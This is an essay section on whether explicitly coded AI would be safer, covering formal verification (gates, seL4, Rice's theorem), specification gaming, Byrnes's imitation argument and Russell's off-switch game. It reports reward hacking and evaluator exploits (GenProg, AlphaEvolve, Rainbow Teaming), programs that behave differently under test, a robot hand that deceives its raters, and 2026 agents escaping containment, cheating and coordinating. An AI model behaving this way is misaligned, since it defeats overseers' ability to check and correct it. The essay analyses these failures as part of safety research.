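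Language models also write out their reasoning in words, which supervisors can read without special tools. Byrnes counts this, along with the models' reliance on human concepts, as a possible safety benefit that a new kind of AI might lack. But the words don't always match the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues had the model add 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard school method of carrying the one.

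Cyc's explanations can't go wrong in this way, because the steps it displays are the ones it used to reach the answer. A system that learned its knowledge and reasoned over it explicitly could also keep an accurate record of each decision. But many lines of that record might refer to concepts with labels like ENTITY 92852384, and people would still have to work out what those labels meant.

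## What could be proved about such a system

With formal verification, engineers can sometimes give a machine-checked proof that a system has a property without understanding all of the system. A test of a calculator might try a million pairs of numbers, while a proof covers every pair the calculator accepts. Engineers have verified explicit code for decades, which is one reason people hope AI built from code would be safer. But Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, warn that a proof applies only if its assumptions are true of the real system and that the property proved may be weaker than the one people need.

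### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known plan for applying this to advanced AI is "guaranteed safe AI", set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI, or just its output, against both and issues a certificate that other people can check. Ideally the certificate is a proof, but it may only put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

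Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing can provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades possible versions of each part of its framework. The weakest world model is a trained black box, better ones are causal models that experts have audited, and the best are models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. Probabilistic programs are one of the paper's preferred ways to write a world model, because people can read them and they represent uncertainty explicitly.

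### A drone that cannot leave its area

Suppose a drone flies back and forth along a line and must stay within 100 metres of the centre. Its position is x. Every second a controller chooses a movement u, and the wind adds an unknown movement w of up to 2 metres in either direction. The world model is

next x = x + u + w, where |w| ≤ 2

and the specification is that |x| ≤ 100 at every second. (A real drone has momentum, so a full model would also include its speed.)

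A neural network proposes each movement, and a short program called the gate checks it. If x + u is between −98 and 98, the gate lets the movement through. Otherwise the gate replaces it with a movement of 5 metres towards the centre.

| Position | Network's proposal | Planned position | Gate's decision | Furthest out the wind could push it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +10 | 50 | Accept | 52 |
| 90 | +8 | 98 | Accept | 100 |
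| 95 | +8 | 103 | Replace with −5 | 92 |
| −99 | −1 | −100 | Replace with +5 | −96 |

To prove this, suppose the drone is inside its area now. If the gate accepts the proposal, the planned position is at most 98 metres out and the wind adds at most 2, so the drone stays inside. If the gate replaces the proposal, a drone between 0 and 100 heads for a point between −5 and 95, so the wind can't take it past 97. By symmetry, the same holds on the other side. The drone is therefore still inside one second later, and the same argument applies to every second after that.

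The proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses its movements, so it would hold even if the network were trying to escape. The key step was finding a region that the drone can never leave once inside. For complicated systems, finding such a region can be very hard, but checking it is much easier. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* therefore proposes using AI to search for certificates of this kind and a small, trusted program to check them.

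A gust that moves the drone 4 metres could still push it out to 102 metres. The proof would still be valid, but it would rest on a wrong world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the drone stays inside for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million per second, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and 42% for ten days. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs of model error, with a backup controller ready to take over.

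### The seL4 kernel and DARPA's helicopter

The standard example of a large proof about software is the one for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the team had verified 7,500 lines of its C code by 2009, with a proof of 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, though the team thought it could repeat the work in under ten. Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification found another 144.

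CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine code, took much less work. Fisher and colleagues put it at three person-years and *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) at six. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. A correct compiler is easy to define, since the translated program must do what the original does, but a correct kernel has no short definition. CompCert also works in more than ten independent stages, which its author could verify one at a time, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other. Some explicit code is therefore harder to verify than other code, and an AI whose parts all affected one another would be hard to verify.

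DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested verified software against professional hackers in a programme called HACMS. At the start, the hackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote its software in about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new code was free of a common class of memory errors and ignored any command without the right credentials, a weaker result than the full correctness proved for seL4. The hackers then had six weeks and all the source code, but couldn't break in.

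In the next round, seL4 divided the computer that managed the quadcopter's missions into two sealed compartments, and Boeing did the same on an unmanned helicopter. The hackers received full control of the compartment that ran the camera software. They destroyed that software during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The researchers later added a verified program that kept each aircraft inside a set area, much like the gate in the drone example. Nobody had to verify the camera software, and a neural network could have taken its place.

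### How AI changed the cost of proof

In 2025 and 2026 language models took over much of the work of writing proofs. A talk from Lean (2026), the project that develops the proof language of the same name, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety-checking component of the programming language Move. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

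In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into general statements and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. It also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

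These proofs establish less than seL4's, because a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. However, they cover software that other people wrote without verification in mind. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues advised against attempting this, because verifying existing code was so much harder than developing code and its proof together.

The financial savings are less clear. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seL4 proof consists of about 70,000 separate goals, or 140,000 including those from earlier versions. At one AI agent's average price of $12.60 per problem, proving them would cost about $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The original proof took 11 person-years, not counting tools, or $1.65 million at an assumed $150,000 per person-year. On these figures, AI saves time and scarce expertise more than money. But the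 price may fall quickly, since an agent from Amazon cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as Xu and colleagues' own agent on problems that both could solve.

### Verifying a neural network directly

Researchers can also try to prove something about the neural network itself. Suppose a network receives a number between 0 and 1, two of its units each pass that number on unchanged, and the output is the difference between them, which is always 0. A quick verifier that records only the range of each unit, 0 to 1, can narrow the output only to between −1 and 1. This imprecision tends to grow from layer to layer, until the result is too vague to be useful.

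An exact verifier can avoid this by considering separate cases. A common type of unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and passes the sum on when it is positive, so each unit has two cases. A network with 300 of these units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Good verifiers rule out many combinations at once, as SAT solvers do, but leading language models have billions of weights. Dalrymple and colleagues write that existing methods sometimes work only for restricted classes of networks, and usually prove facts about inputs and outputs. Ammann thinks it may not be feasible to prove directly that a network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable.

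Ordinary code can also have a huge number of possible paths, but its programmers usually know why each part is there and can turn those reasons into steps of a proof. Nobody can give a comparable reason for an individual weight in a neural network. A program found by automated search would have the same disadvantage, unless the search also looked for a proof.

### Rice's theorem

Some limits apply to every kind of AI. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. Safety is such a property if "safe" means never producing certain results.

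*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which it models as a language model connected to a computer that can run any program. Suppose someone has a predictor that reads an agent's code and always answers "safe" or "unsafe". An adversary can build an agent that contains the predictor and a copy of its own code, and that runs the predictor on itself. If the answer is "unsafe", the agent does only harmless things, and if the answer is "safe", it runs a dangerous program, so the predictor is wrong either way. The predictor's designer could add an exception for this agent, but the new predictor would fail on another agent built the same way.

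Replacing the neural network with explicit code wouldn't avoid the theorem's limits, since the theorem applies to programs in general. One pass through a language model is a limited computation that always finishes. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the model can run other programs and react to their results.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a verifier could run an agent until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. Franco and Gershenson show that this can take far too long. If an agent remembers its last ten inputs, each a digit from 0 to 9, a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses may have to check 10,000,000,009 situations before it can rule out a dangerous one. Reading the agent's code doesn't solve the problem in general, because the worst cases are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited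 time.

The usual reply is that designers don't need a predictor that works for every agent, because they can accept only programs that come with a proof. Franco and Gershenson prove that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent will also fail to certify some safe ones. This limitation is often acceptable. The drone's gate also blocks some harmless movements. HACMS researchers wrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language deliberately designed so that it can't express every computation, which made the programs easier to verify.

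As with AlphaProof, an AI that nobody trusts can write the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used Lean to check proofs that AI systems wrote about cryptographic software. Franco and Gershenson accept that people can build safe agents, so their title overstates their theorems. The theorems leave open whether an agent can be both provably safe and capable enough to be worth having.

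The result about groups of agents is a more practical concern. Two agents that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. For example, one might run a dangerous program only when it receives a certain message, and the other might only send that message. Requiring each agent to behave safely whatever messages it receives would prevent this, but two agents could still each carry out a harmless-looking half of a dangerous computation. Similarly, two purchasing agents that can each spend £500 can together spend £1,000. Russell's example of an agent that can't overspend avoids this because only one component can place orders.

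### Proofs that rest on a wrong model

A proof holds only within its world model, which is a more serious objection than Rice's theorem. Even ordinary verified software fails for this reason. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression program. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program runs on and the proof did not cover. Random testing also found bugs in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, both in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time revealed no errors in the verified middle of the compiler, although the same tests found errors in that part of every other compiler tested.

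Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells help with these, but the zlib and CompCert cases support their argument. Engineers can at least fix gaps in what a proof covers by extending it to the runtime or the hardware.

Doing this for people and societies looks much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest treating people the way the drone's model treats the wind. The model would list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof would have to cover every case.

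This works when the list is short. A car's designers might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to a certain speed. But suppose an AI gives medical advice, and its designers want to prove that no patient will come to harm. If they allow for patients taking ten times the recommended dose, hardly any useful prescription can be proved safe. If they assume that patients follow instructions, the proof won't cover patients who don't. For an economy or an election, experts don't even agree on which causes to include.

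Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as in the drone example, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. That works for wind, but it would be hard to say how likely a model of an economy is to be wrong. The second is that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take control would need an accurate model of the world, so if AI can become that dangerous, such models must be possible. This is plausible, but the AI's model could be one that no person can check. The third reply, which is better, is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and critics can challenge them. That is a benefit, but it falls short of the guarantee in the plan's name.

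### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. According to Ammann, who later took over as director, the original aim in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper", a much more ambitious version of the drone's gate.

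The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but he now expected general-purpose AI to acquire most of these skills anyway. He thought he would probably have rejected all the applicants, so ARIA cancelled the competition. It moved the £18 million to the tools that AI systems and people would use to write and check proofs.

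ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. Its *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems use.

In a revised thesis published in May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and other designs. Ammann expects trust to rest mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, because machines can check the rest. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. AI agents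 still have to be reliable to be useful in this work, so Ammann also lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working through changes of paradigm.

After the change, the programme was still committed to formal proof, but its main target was now the things AI produces rather than the behaviour of powerful AI. A verified firewall, for example, would limit the damage a hostile AI could do through the connection it protects, but wouldn't make the AI less hostile.

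### Does the AI itself need to be non-neural?

Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify how developers build the AI at the centre of their design, and they accept that it may be impossible to interpret. The table separates goals that need only a verified output, or a verified gate around the AI, from goals that need more.

| Goal | What someone would have to prove | Would a non-neural AI help? |
|---|---|---|
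| A library that never crashes on inputs of up to 64 megabytes | A property of the finished code | Little; a neural network can write the code and the proof |
| A drone that stays in its area | A property of the gate | Little; a neural network can propose every movement |
| A DNA synthesiser that can't make certain listed pathogens | A property of the machine and its screening software | Little |
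| Medical advice that never harms a patient | A property of the advice and of how patients respond | Little; the missing model of patients is the obstacle for any AI |
| An AI that never plans to deceive its users | A property of the AI's own reasoning | Possibly, if someone could define deception exactly |

Even when developers could verify the AI itself, verifying what it does may be easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well. A program that checks each move against the rules can guarantee that every move is legal, whether it comes from readable code or from billions of weights.

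Most of the benefits that formal verification has shown so far therefore require verifying only an output or a gate, and in 2026 neural networks wrote many of the proofs. A non-neural AI would have a clear advantage mainly in cases where no one can check its actions one at a time and safety depends on how it reasons. These include some of the most worrying cases, such as an AI that advises a government for years. But developers would first need an exact definition of good reasoning, and then a program organised well enough to prove that it meets the definition, and writing the AI in explicit code guarantees neither.

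## Stating what the system should aim for

Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification and still dislike the result if they specified the wrong thing. Unlike a language model, many other systems have code that specifies their goals. A route planner minimises a number, a SAT solver satisfies a list of rules, and the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects would have a reward function, a piece of code that scores what happens to the system. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes pictures a blank space for the reward function in that AGI's source code. He argues that nobody knows what to write there that would keep the AGI from trying to kill everyone.

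Writing down the right goal is a different problem from making the system pursue the goal as written. Suppose a company tells a route planner to minimise the average time its parcels take from depot to doorstep. Nine parcels take 30 minutes each and one, for a remote farm, takes 130, so the average is 40 minutes. If the planner may leave parcels behind, it can cut the average to 30 by never delivering to the farm. An exhaustive search will find that plan every time, because the written goal omits the requirement to deliver every parcel.

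A non-neural design may therefore help a system pursue its stated objective, at least when the search uses that objective directly and doesn't produce a component with a goal of its own. It doesn't improve the objective itself, and a more thorough search makes any mistake in the objective matter more.

### Specification gaming without neural networks

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. An early example comes from Eurisko, which Lenat began in 1976 as a successor to the Automated Mathematician. Eurisko stored its knowledge as human-readable concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb), and it could write new heuristics by altering old ones.

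Each concept in Eurisko had labelled slots, including one called Worth, whose value could go up to 1,000. The journalist George Johnson describes how Eurisko designed fleets for Traveller, a game of space battles. When simulated battles showed that armour easily stopped energy guns, Eurisko lowered the Worth of "Energy Gun" from 500 to 100. Another slot, My Creator, at first contained Lenat's name in every concept, but gradually more of these slots contained the names of heuristics.

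Heuristics also gained Worth by contributing to valuable discoveries. One new heuristic soon reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat could not see what was so good about it. He eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat put there, so he moved a small part of the program where they could not change it. Readable code probably helped him find the fault but had not prevented it.

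GenProg, a later program, used genetic programming to repair faulty software, keeping whichever random alterations passed the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that when researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of text files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses almost no processor time.

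The complete specification for sorting is that the output must be in order and contain exactly the numbers in the input. A proof of both conditions would have ruled out the empty list. Most goals outside mathematics and software have no such specification, and even experts leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. The table gives some examples, the last from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and the rest from Lehman and colleagues.

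| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual creature that travels fast | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| A virtual creature that jumps | How high the block that began lowest rose | A long pole with a heavy top, which toppled and swung its foot into the air |
| A better system of lenses | Optical quality within formal limits | A design twice as good as earlier ones, with one lens more than 20 metres thick |
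| A stable arrangement of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physics model | All the atoms at the same point |
| Safe brakes for aircraft landing on a ship | Low stress in a simulation | A force too large for the computer to store, which it recorded as zero |
| A circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second | The output's strength, frequency and steadiness over two milliseconds | A radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers |

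The virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 (first row) had small neural networks as controllers, but evolution rather than gradient descent shaped them, and a tower can fall over without a controller. The creatures also exploited bugs in the simulated physics. The simulator made small errors when body parts moved quickly, and some swimmers twitched in a way that turned these errors into speed. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault that threw them into the air.

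A search can even produce programs that behave differently under test, and this requires neither a neural network nor any understanding of what a test is. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to study simple self-copying programs without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up copying. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

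The same thing can happen when the objective is right but the world model is wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary method to train a small controller inside a neural network's imitation of the video game *Doom*. The controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever launching a fireball. These movements earned a high score in the model, but they depended on errors that the real game doesn't contain. A search-heavy system that plans with any imperfect world model, neural or explicit, runs the same risk, because the plans that look best are often the ones the model is most wrong about.

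These stories show that specification gaming doesn't depend on neural networks. It needs only a score that differs from what people want and a search good enough to find the difference. The stories can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from the work of people who answered a request for surprising results. Researchers usually fixed each loophole once they saw it, but the physicists modeling carbon atoms gave up after their repaired model produced a second impossible structure.

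### When language models write the candidates

Replacing random changes with a language model's suggestions hasn't solved the problem so far, even though the model can predict what people usually mean. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw a "cheating phenomenon". Some evaluators checked only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at all those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

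Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, gives another case in *math discovery at scale*. The team asked for polygons in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four other corners. Their first evaluator accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot, which made the differences between the distances too small for the evaluator to detect. Exact arithmetic would have rejected these polygons.

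*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. An AI critic checked each set-up for known loopholes before the search began. It caught common ones, but new ones still appeared often. One program defined its own type of list that redefined "length", so an evaluator that used this length could count five items as a thousand.

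The study also shows why people use imperfect scores. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with five hyperplanes, the equivalent of flat planes in higher dimensions. Scoring only complete solutions gave the search no way to measure progress. The obvious remedy was partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but the mathematician warned that a solution that cuts 99% of them may look nothing like one that cuts them all. The users who succeeded ran short experiments, looked for loopholes, changed the score and started again. That works for geometry, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but it would be a poor way to find the right goal for an AI that can cause permanent harm on its first attempt.

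*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports reward hacking in safety research too, when researchers used AlphaEvolve to design better probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved probes also improved less on the final tests than expected.

One loophole in the evaluator can spoil a run of evolutionary search. If a legitimate program can score at most 90 and one that exploits the loophole scores 1,000, the exploiting program's descendants soon take over. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a defence called Vesper, in which a second AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If the agent decides that the code exploits the evaluator, Vesper doesn't build on that candidate.

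The second agent can make mistakes too. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 system called ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle needed. The aim was to cover as many combinations of skills as possible. In one test, the first model began writing simple code under comments that listed impressive but unrelated skills, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

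### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Chatbots seldom take ordinary requests as literally as the route planner did. Someone who asks one for help selling paperclips gets a marketing plan and not a plot to turn the world into paperclips. Byrnes thinks this good sense comes from the way language models learn, and that a new kind of AI would lose it. His argument has five main premises:

1. Language models get nearly all their competence from imitation. Pre-training turns an observation, such as that the next letter is "a", directly into a behaviour, writing "a" in that situation.
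2. Decent conduct comes with that competence. Human habits, desires and beliefs lie behind the text, and people who are kind in it are usually not preparing a betrayal.
3. A system that gets its competence from reward doesn't copy people in this way. It can learn everything about what they do and want without wanting any of it.
4. Its own desires come from its reward function, which is computer code. The code shapes them as written, whatever the programmers meant.
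5. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that makes kindness and respect for norms rewarding in themselves.

He concludes that a powerful system of this kind would by default treat people as something to manipulate, and that any kindness it showed would probably be an act.

Byrnes explains the third premise by imagining someone watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds people joining it. These facts are useful to an observer who already likes ice cream, but they don't make anyone like it. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with others, so they find it hard to imagine a mind that learns only the facts. Byrnes thinks evolution built this pull into the brain's reward function.

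Byrnes illustrates the first premise with a made-up example. A network with random weights might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct answer to a difficult mathematical problem. Pre-training raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and training on automatically checked answers to 30%. In bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance, pre-training contributes about 156 out of 164, or 95%, though Byrnes puts the share at 99%. The invented numbers illustrate what he means by "nearly all" but are not evidence for it.

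The argument doesn't depend on weights, so it also covers a planner that searches for whatever best meets an objective written in code, provided the planner knows about people and can affect them. A SAT solver that arranges components on a chip can't manipulate anyone, because its rules describe only components.

Byrnes thinks a good reward function would look more like readable code than like a trained network. He guesses that the human genome specifies compassion and respect for norms in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If somebody discovered those lines, being able to write them directly into a system would be a great advantage.

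### Is imitation really what protects people?

Byrnes acknowledges that the contrast with today's language models is getting weaker. Training on human preferences changes a model only slightly, but training on automatically checked tasks rewards any method that passes the check. He cites reports from heavy users that the resulting "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. If developers keep relying more on training with automatically checked tasks, language models may depend much less on imitation in a few years.

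In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio discusses incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. He hypothesises that both stages of training contributed. Reward training may produce systems that look for whatever achieves their goals, and staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Imitation may add to this, because self-preservation and control are common themes in human writing. If he is right, imitation teaches bad habits as well as good ones. A system that had never read human text would not pick up those bad habits, but self-preservation could still help it achieve its goals.

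A better test would compare reward training with different amounts of relevant imitation. An OpenAI project from 2022, which Dharna and colleagues describe, comes close. Researchers trained a network to imitate people playing *Minecraft*, then rewarded it for obtaining items. A quirk of the game let a player make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. The network that had imitated videos of the whole game exploited this quirk and failed to learn even how to make a wooden pickaxe. A version specialised in the first few minutes of play, when people reliably make simple tools, did not exploit it. The researchers thought this version could already craft items well enough to be rewarded for doing so.

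This supports Byrnes's view that imitation protects against bad rewards, but only where the imitated behaviour is already strong enough to compete with exploiting the loophole. The evidence is a single case from a game, and it concerns skill more than kindness.

A hybrid system might keep some of this protection by using a language model to interpret instructions. If a manager asked for quick deliveries, the model could add that every parcel must arrive and that vans must obey the speed limit, and a search algorithm would then plan the routes. This would probably prevent many of the older failures, since a current language model would likely notice that an empty list passes a test for sorted order.

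Byrnes doubts that it would be enough for a powerful system, because a strong search also looks for mistakes in the judge. A judge that penalises only the bad behaviour it detects also leaves open whether the system should avoid bad behaviour or avoid getting caught. Dharna and colleagues report an example of the first difficulty from Rainbow Teaming, in which an evolutionary search looked for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe, and the search filled its collection with prompts that made this second model label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers got better results by having a judge compare answers instead of scoring each one.

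A language model is a safer judge of a few finished plans than of every candidate in a long search. Suppose it wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000, and that its mistakes are independent. If it judges 10 bad plans, the chance that it approves at least one is about 1%. If it judges 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%. A wrongly approved plan may also have the highest score, because it violates a restriction that the good plans satisfy. However, limiting the search may make the system less capable.

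### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell proposes leaving the final goal out of the machine. Under what he calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its own objectives, but he wants machines whose actions achieve people's objectives instead. His design has three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what they are, and it treats human behaviour as evidence about them.

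An assistance game puts these principles into mathematical form. A person and a machine share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The person's choices, instructions and objections give the machine information about the payoff, so the machine may do better by asking or waiting than by acting on its first guess.

Russell's main example is a robot with an off switch. If the robot has the fixed objective of fetching coffee, it has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If it is instead unsure what people want, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, since a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something the robot doesn't.

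Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Doing nothing is worth 0. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

If it first asks a person who always knows the right answer, the person approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

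Asking is worth 3 more, which is exactly the loss that the person prevents.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The machine gains 10 only if the action is good and the person approves it, and loses 10 if the action is bad and the person approves it anyway:

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. The table also shows what a refusal tells the machine, by Bayes' rule.

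| Chance that the person errs | Value of asking | Chance the action was good after a refusal | Machine's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0% | Ask |
| 0.1 | 6 | 21% | Ask |
| 0.2 | 5 | 37% | Ask |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | Either |
| 0.4 | 3 | 61% | Act at once |

When the person errs 10% of the time, a refusal cuts the chance that the action is good from 70% to 21%. Going ahead would then lose nearly 6 on average, so maximizing expected value gives the machine a reason to obey. When the person errs 40% of the time, the action is still more likely to be good than bad after a refusal, so a machine that only maximized expected value would ignore the person.

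The limit of 0.3 is the machine's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. If it assigns probability p to an action being good, and p is above one half, asking a person helps only when the person's error rate e is below 1 − p. A machine that is 99% sure therefore defers only to people who err less than 1% of the time. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but a confidently mistaken machine will stop deferring when people most need it to defer.

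If the bad outcome has a value of −1,000 instead of −10, the machine clearly should not act at once, and the value of asking is 7 − 307e. Asking is then better than doing nothing only if the person errs less than about 2.3% of the time. For very dangerous actions, the machine should often not offer the person the choice.

### Modelling human error

This approach requires the machine to represent its uncertainty and update it correctly, so explicit probabilistic models suit it well. In a probabilistic program, 0.7 and e would be labelled quantities that engineers could inspect and edit. Engineers could also test whether a refusal lowers the machine's confidence as much as it should. A neural network can behave as if it were uncertain, but its developers usually can't identify the number that makes it defer.

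However, the machine can only learn preferences that its program allows for. If none of its hypotheses includes a wish for privacy, it will attribute every objection to a hidden camera to something else, perhaps the camera's colour. Instead of writing down the goal, the designers have to write down the possible goals and how likely each one is.

They also have to say how people make mistakes. A father who always loses at chess to his six-year-old may be playing badly or losing on purpose. His moves could be the same in both cases, so watching more games won't reveal which it is without some assumption about his skill or his motives. The same is true of a person who keeps smoking, or who votes for a policy that makes them poorer. A machine that treats every choice as correct learns to promote people's mistakes, but one that treats too many choices as mistakes learns to overrule people.

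Errors in this part of the model can undo the benefits of deferring. Suppose the person in the off-switch example errs 10% of the time, but the machine estimates 35%. It acts immediately, for an expected value of 4, when deferring would have given it 6. Overestimating people's reliability is also dangerous. If the machine assumes a 10% error rate, an approval raises its confidence in the action from 70% to about 95%. But if the person couldn't see what was happening and guessed, its confidence should have stayed at 70%.

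The machine's own behaviour can affect how often people err. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed to be grasping an object better. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. That system was optimized for people's approval, which is not the same as satisfying their preferences. A machine in a well-designed assistance game would gain nothing by misleading people, because a misled person gives it no useful information. But its model of human error would have to include being misled by camera angles, a problem the experimenters hadn't foreseen. They fixed it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

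The open topics Russell lists for his approach include people's irrationality, which he connects with psychology and neuroscience, and the existence of many people, which he connects with moral philosophy and economics. If one resident wants a night bus and another wants silence, better evidence about both of them won't determine how much weight each should get. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision becomes part of the specification.

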